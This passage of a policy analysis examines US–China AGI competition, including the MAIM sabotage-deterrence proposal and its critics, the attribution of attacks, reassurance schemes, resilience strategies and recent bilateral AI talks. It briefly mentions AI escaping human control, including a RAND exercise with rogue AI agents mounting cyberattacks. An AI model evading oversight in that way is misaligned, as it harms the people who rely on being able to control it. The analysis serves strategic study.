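China's incentives would change most if it could no longer keep up by copying American AI, because it would then have less to lose from damaging it. Even so, Chinese leaders would probably step up spying and investment and put pressure on American supplies of rare earths before they tried force. They would also have to believe that an attack could set back several large American companies at once. Burdette and Demelash's second and third variables therefore discourage open attack even when the first is most alarming.

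### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

In a report for CNAS published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or exists and uses what he calls "informed speculation" to consider what the United States and China would do. He does not estimate how likely AGI is, though the report is sometimes read as a forecast of conflict.

The report describes five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. The last two could hurt the country that has AGI. A rival that understood this might expect a smaller first-mover advantage, though an AI that escaped American control could also harm China.

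Burdette and Demelash's variables suggest a different likely attacker in each of the report's four phases.

| Phase | Country with the stronger motive to attack | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Both pursuing AGI | The one that expects to lose | Doubt about whether and when AGI will arrive |
| One on the cusp | The one behind | Difficulty of recognising the moment, and the leader's nuclear weapons |
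| One has AGI | The one with AGI, to keep its monopoly | The rival's nuclear weapons |
| Both have AGI | The one putting it to use more slowly | The rival's nuclear weapons and its AGI |

The first phase, which is the present one, has the weakest motive, because both countries can still hope to win.

Stokes makes nine recommendations to the US government. Several are routine, such as tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels on AI and helping society cope with disruption. Another is to rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project, though participants in the exercise could decide not to intervene.

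Press accounts emphasized the passages on force more than the summary does. They reported that if China made a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, Stokes wanted the government to consider strikes on the datacentres behind it, possibly before the AGI was finished. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have missed the difference between considering strikes and recommending them.

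The coverage may matter more in Beijing than in Washington. Stokes worked in the Obama administration and does not speak for the current government, but Chinese officials may wonder whether he is saying in public what serving officials say in private. If they concluded that the United States would bomb a successful Chinese project, they would have reason to hide it, disperse it and prepare to retaliate. They might also come to see conflict over AI as inevitable, which is Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable. The two governments can also learn each other's intentions through direct talks. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes wants to use that channel to discuss AGI.

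## Proposals to deter or avert attacks on AI programmes

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace between AI rivals, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage. Critics think this would make attacks more likely. They would rather protect AI programmes so that attacks fail, or reassure rivals so that they have less reason to attack.

### The logic of MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

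The paper predicts that other great powers would try to stop a country from dominating everyone else with superintelligence, or from endangering everyone by losing control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect sabotage to be feasible because datacentres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on better models.

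A worried state would begin with espionage. If espionage did not settle its fears, it could move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on datacentres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps would give the rival several chances to stop.

To limit escalation, the rest of the paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke them, build datacentres away from cities, and work towards inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. It also recommends that they avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid to dominate.

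### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If it expects that, China will act, and will delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

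Delaney's 70 per cent estimate, mentioned earlier, is for the first claim. He gives each of the other two a 60 per cent chance, assuming the claims before it hold. Multiplying all three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM restrains the United States. His figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States refuses to back down. On these figures, MAIM would produce a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as often as it would succeed.

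Whether MAIM will happen is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Delaney thinks its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone convinced that a rushed superintelligence would be uncontrollable might accept a serious risk of war to slow its development.

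For the second claim to be true, China would have to notice the American project, decide that it had gone too far, and have a way to set it back.

### Seeing how close a rival is

Spies and satellites can count datacentres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A foreign intelligence service would also have to watch at least a dozen American developers, some with several sites.

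Progress might be too fast for rivals to follow. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to react if the final stage took months or years. A much faster final stage could catch China unawares, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is about to build superintelligence. If spies detected 90 per cent of real attempts, but also reported an attempt in 10 per cent of the years when there was none, about two-thirds of their warnings would be false. Governments would make the problem worse by hiding their progress, and spying meant only to check for danger could look like theft.

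Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence raises the odds of conflict, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, finds this circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it is supposed to use the threat to get the inspections. It could threaten something else, such as the rival's other industries, though the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

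### Deciding when a project has gone too far

Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help. This would be hard to recognise from outside. If the human share of a company's research falls a little each month, a rival will have no obvious moment to act.

MIRI adds that a government that waited for fully automated research would be acting at the last possible moment. It fears the final stage could be over before anyone responded, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have that stage lasting months to years. MIRI would set the threshold for action earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large datacentres, which outsiders can see. But the United States and China both passed that threshold long ago, so enforcing it now would mean each threatening a large part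 of the other's economy.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) of Columbia University doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence. She points out that a government must specify what it wants to deter, and nobody can yet describe this technology or list reliable signs that it is near. If everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to deter its development. She thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI. Similarly, they have failed to stop hacking in general but have had more success in deterring specific cyberattacks.

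Hendrycks and Khoja had partly answered Lonergan two months earlier, arguing that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders.

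These examples support MAIM less than they seem to. If the grid failed or a jet crossed a border, both governments would know at once that something serious had happened, but a developer that handed a little more of its research over to AI might not notice that it had passed a red line.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) made the earliest detailed criticism of MAIM, days after it appeared. The RAND researchers doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI is also sceptical of subtler methods. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy of the model, and Stuxnet damaged only a fraction of the centrifuges at one plant. In the strategy games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often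 sabotage each other's AI, and both continue developing it more slowly.

Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated enough to be vulnerable. He also suggests that a saboteur might not need to destroy anything, because American officials might not trust a model with weapons if they suspected that someone had tampered with it, even if the suspicion came from a bluff.

Rehman and his colleagues have a deeper objection. A government that gives up its project loses the project, which is also all it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose it values success at 100, the attempt costs 10, and rivals would stop it with probability s. By racing it can expect

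100 × (1 − s) − 10

while staying out gets it nothing. It will race unless s is above 90 per cent, and nobody has shown that sabotage is nearly that reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend more on protection. If that raises the cost of the attempt from 10 to 30, a 70 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter it. They also want states to reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, above all fully automated research, so that developers choose safer ones. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker kind of MAIM, which slows a race and makes it somewhat safer but falls far short of preventing anyone from winning it.

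MAIM would succeed if, after a warning or minor sabotage, a government stopped automated research or let inspectors in. It would fail if the project continued at secret or well-protected sites, or if the attacked project turned out to be ordinary. No publicly known event fits any of these descriptions.

### Threats between nuclear powers

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks MAD's clear red line. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace because striking first was pointless, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He had earlier warned, with Rehman and Mueller, of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

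Hendrycks and Khoja think critics take the comparison with mutual assured destruction too literally. They say MAIM prevents a project from succeeding rather than punishing an attack, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the strikes of June 2025 still delayed its programme by only months.

They also reject Rehman and his colleagues' charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotaging its project is self-defence. International law does not currently support this view, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger.

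Delaney's third claim concerns whether the United States would back down. He thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. A president could also attribute the slowdown to the country's own safety worries, which would be less humiliating than giving in to China. But China would have to slow down too. If it sabotaged American AI while expanding its own, Washington would probably see an attempt to overtake it and respond with force.

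Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of catching up by copying. Threats of retaliation may also work least well against Russia if its leaders come to think they will lose their independence anyway.

### Attribution

Sabotage does the same damage to a project whoever carries it out, so Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution. But they also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage does this poorly. The victim might blame a fault in its own equipment or the wrong country, and would not know whose demands to meet. To send a warning, a saboteur has to identify itself, at least in private, and then it risks retaliation.

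A state can threaten to retaliate if its AI programme is sabotaged, but the attacker may expect to go unidentified. If the sabotage would bring the attacker 10 units of benefit and retaliation would do it 50 units of harm, the threat deters only if the attacker sees at least a one in five chance that the victim will identify it and respond. A missile strike would easily meet that condition, but a well-hidden cyberattack might not, so the threat is weakest against the covert attacks that states are most likely to try.

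AI could make it harder to find out who was responsible for an attack. In a RAND exercise described by Predd and colleagues, people playing the president's advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. In a real crisis, a government might have to decide whether to blame a rival, a criminal group or an AI that nobody was directing, and a government that was behind the attack could encourage the confusion.

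### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three. A state can harden, hide or duplicate its AI programme so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure and reward its rival, for instance by being open about its work or sharing technology, so that leaving the programme alone looks better than attacking it.

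Most governments would want some of each approach, but the approaches conflict. Inspectors can't check a site that the government is hiding, and a state can't both harden its datacentres and leave them vulnerable to show good intentions. Delaney shows how much the resulting policies differ.

| Decision | If the aim is to make MAIM work | If the aim is to let the United States race safely |
|---|---|---|
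| Where to put datacentres | In remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people | In hardened sites, with training spread over several of them |
| Security against state hackers | Short of the highest level, so that rivals can see in | As strong as possible |
| Response to sabotage | Negotiate a slowdown on both sides | Retaliate severely |

The second column's proposal would be hard for American companies to accept, because a security gap that lets China look at a model might also let China or a criminal group steal it. Few companies would leave such a gap for the sake of international stability, and few politicians would defend those that did if a model were stolen.

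Hardening also creates a dangerous period before it is finished. Suppose an attack on American datacentres would have a 50 per cent chance of working today but only 10 per cent once the United States had dispersed and protected them. A Chinese government already thinking about an attack would see its opportunity disappearing, as German generals did when Russia was building railways. Quiet, gradual measures that look like ordinary preparation for floods and power cuts would be less provocative than a crash programme.

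Some protective measures conflict less with reassurance. Storing copies of models in several places and keeping spare transformers would help a developer recover from an attack without concealing anything from inspectors. These measures would not save a training run in progress, but they would reduce what an attacker could gain.

### Convincing a rival that it will survive

A country leading in AI could also try to remove the fear that might prompt a rival to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not threaten their existence even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is a version of the commitment problem, and they use a simple game-theoretic model to show which promises might work.

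The leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The rival decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If it does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by doing so. Before the rival decides, the leader can accept a loss as a sign of good faith.

| Cost the leader accepts | Its result if it exploits its advantage | Its result if it holds back |
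|---|---|---|
| 30, paid whatever it does | 70 | −30 |
| 30, paid only if it exploits its advantage | 70 | 0 |
| 120, paid only if it exploits its advantage | −20 | 0 |

A loss that the leader takes whether or not it exploits its advantage changes nothing, because an aggressive leader still gains 100 by exploiting it. Accepting the loss doesn't show that the leader is restrained either. An aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will accept the loss at least as readily as a restrained one. Only the last promise works, because the penalty for exploiting the advantage is larger than the gain, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing whether the leader is aggressive.

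Such a penalty is hard to find. A sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and damage to its reputation would matter less if it no longer needed other countries. Intentions can also change, since a new president might not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, and power might change the president who made it.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps. Congress could insist that presidents consult it before a first strike. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. But a developer can rewrite those documents, anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to ignore them, and China could not rule out a second, secret model.

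One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival. Chips kept abroad may also be within reach of somebody else's enemies, as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf suggest.

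The United States may not need to reassure China completely. China might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If so, even a partly believable promise could be enough to keep China from taking the huge risk of an attack. This is the best argument for restraint, and a reason to start early, while the doubts are still large.

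A record of restraint would make any promise more believable, and the United States has not been building one. *Demonstrating Restraint* is dated 23 February 2026. Five days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, which is close to what a government afraid of American AI would fear most. The Trump administration had also maintained that its 2025 strikes on Iran needed no approval from Congress. Restraint would seem to be working if an American president obeyed a limit on the use of AI when breaking it would have brought an advantage, and China then eased some of its preparations for sabotage. If the United States dropped the limit as soon as it became inconvenient, China would learn not to trust later limits.

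### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI adds to an adversary's forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

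A resilient AI industry lowers s, the chance that an attack on it succeeds, while countermeasures raise q, the share that a country can expect to keep after its rival pulls ahead. In the earlier worked example, countermeasures that let a country keep 0.4 instead of 0.2 would reduce the largest war losses it would accept from 3.2 to 1.4. American countermeasures would therefore make the United States less likely to launch a preventive attack. Good Chinese countermeasures would likewise make a Chinese attack less likely, though no American government is likely to help China develop them.

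Mazarr proposes a similar strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare all of society for accidents and attacks involving AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, and therefore that no single moment would justify a war. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes such gradual progress less certain, but his plan would still be useful if he were wrong about the pace.

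He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries did this, each would know less about the other's infrastructure and the fears he hopes to calm would grow, a weakness in his proposal that he does not resolve.

Resilience is easier to test than the other proposals because accidents and foreign wars provide evidence, such as Yandex's quick recovery and Amazon's slow one. A frontier developer would pass the test if it could resume a large training run within weeks of losing its biggest site. If one such loss could change which country was ahead, Rideout would have failed in its main purpose.

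### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Each of these proposals requires the two governments to talk, if only to explain their threats, and they have begun to do so. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

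Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

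An unwritten agreement is easy to deny and hard to enforce, and the two sides may understand it differently. Lonergan points out that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons involves. They reached a narrower but firmer understanding in November 2024, when both governments stated in their written accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

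Nothing announced in September or November 2026 covers preventive attack. Neither the United States nor China has promised not to attack the other's datacentres, said what kind of AI project it would not tolerate, or accepted inspections. Trump and Xi may have discussed these matters privately, but a private understanding would not reassure the officials who plan for war.

The incident channel may be the most useful result, because it could help with the false alarms and mistaken blame that worry MAIM's critics. If a training run failed in suspicious circumstances, the two governments could at least ask each other about it. This would work only if the other side answered, and no serious AI incident has yet tested the channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
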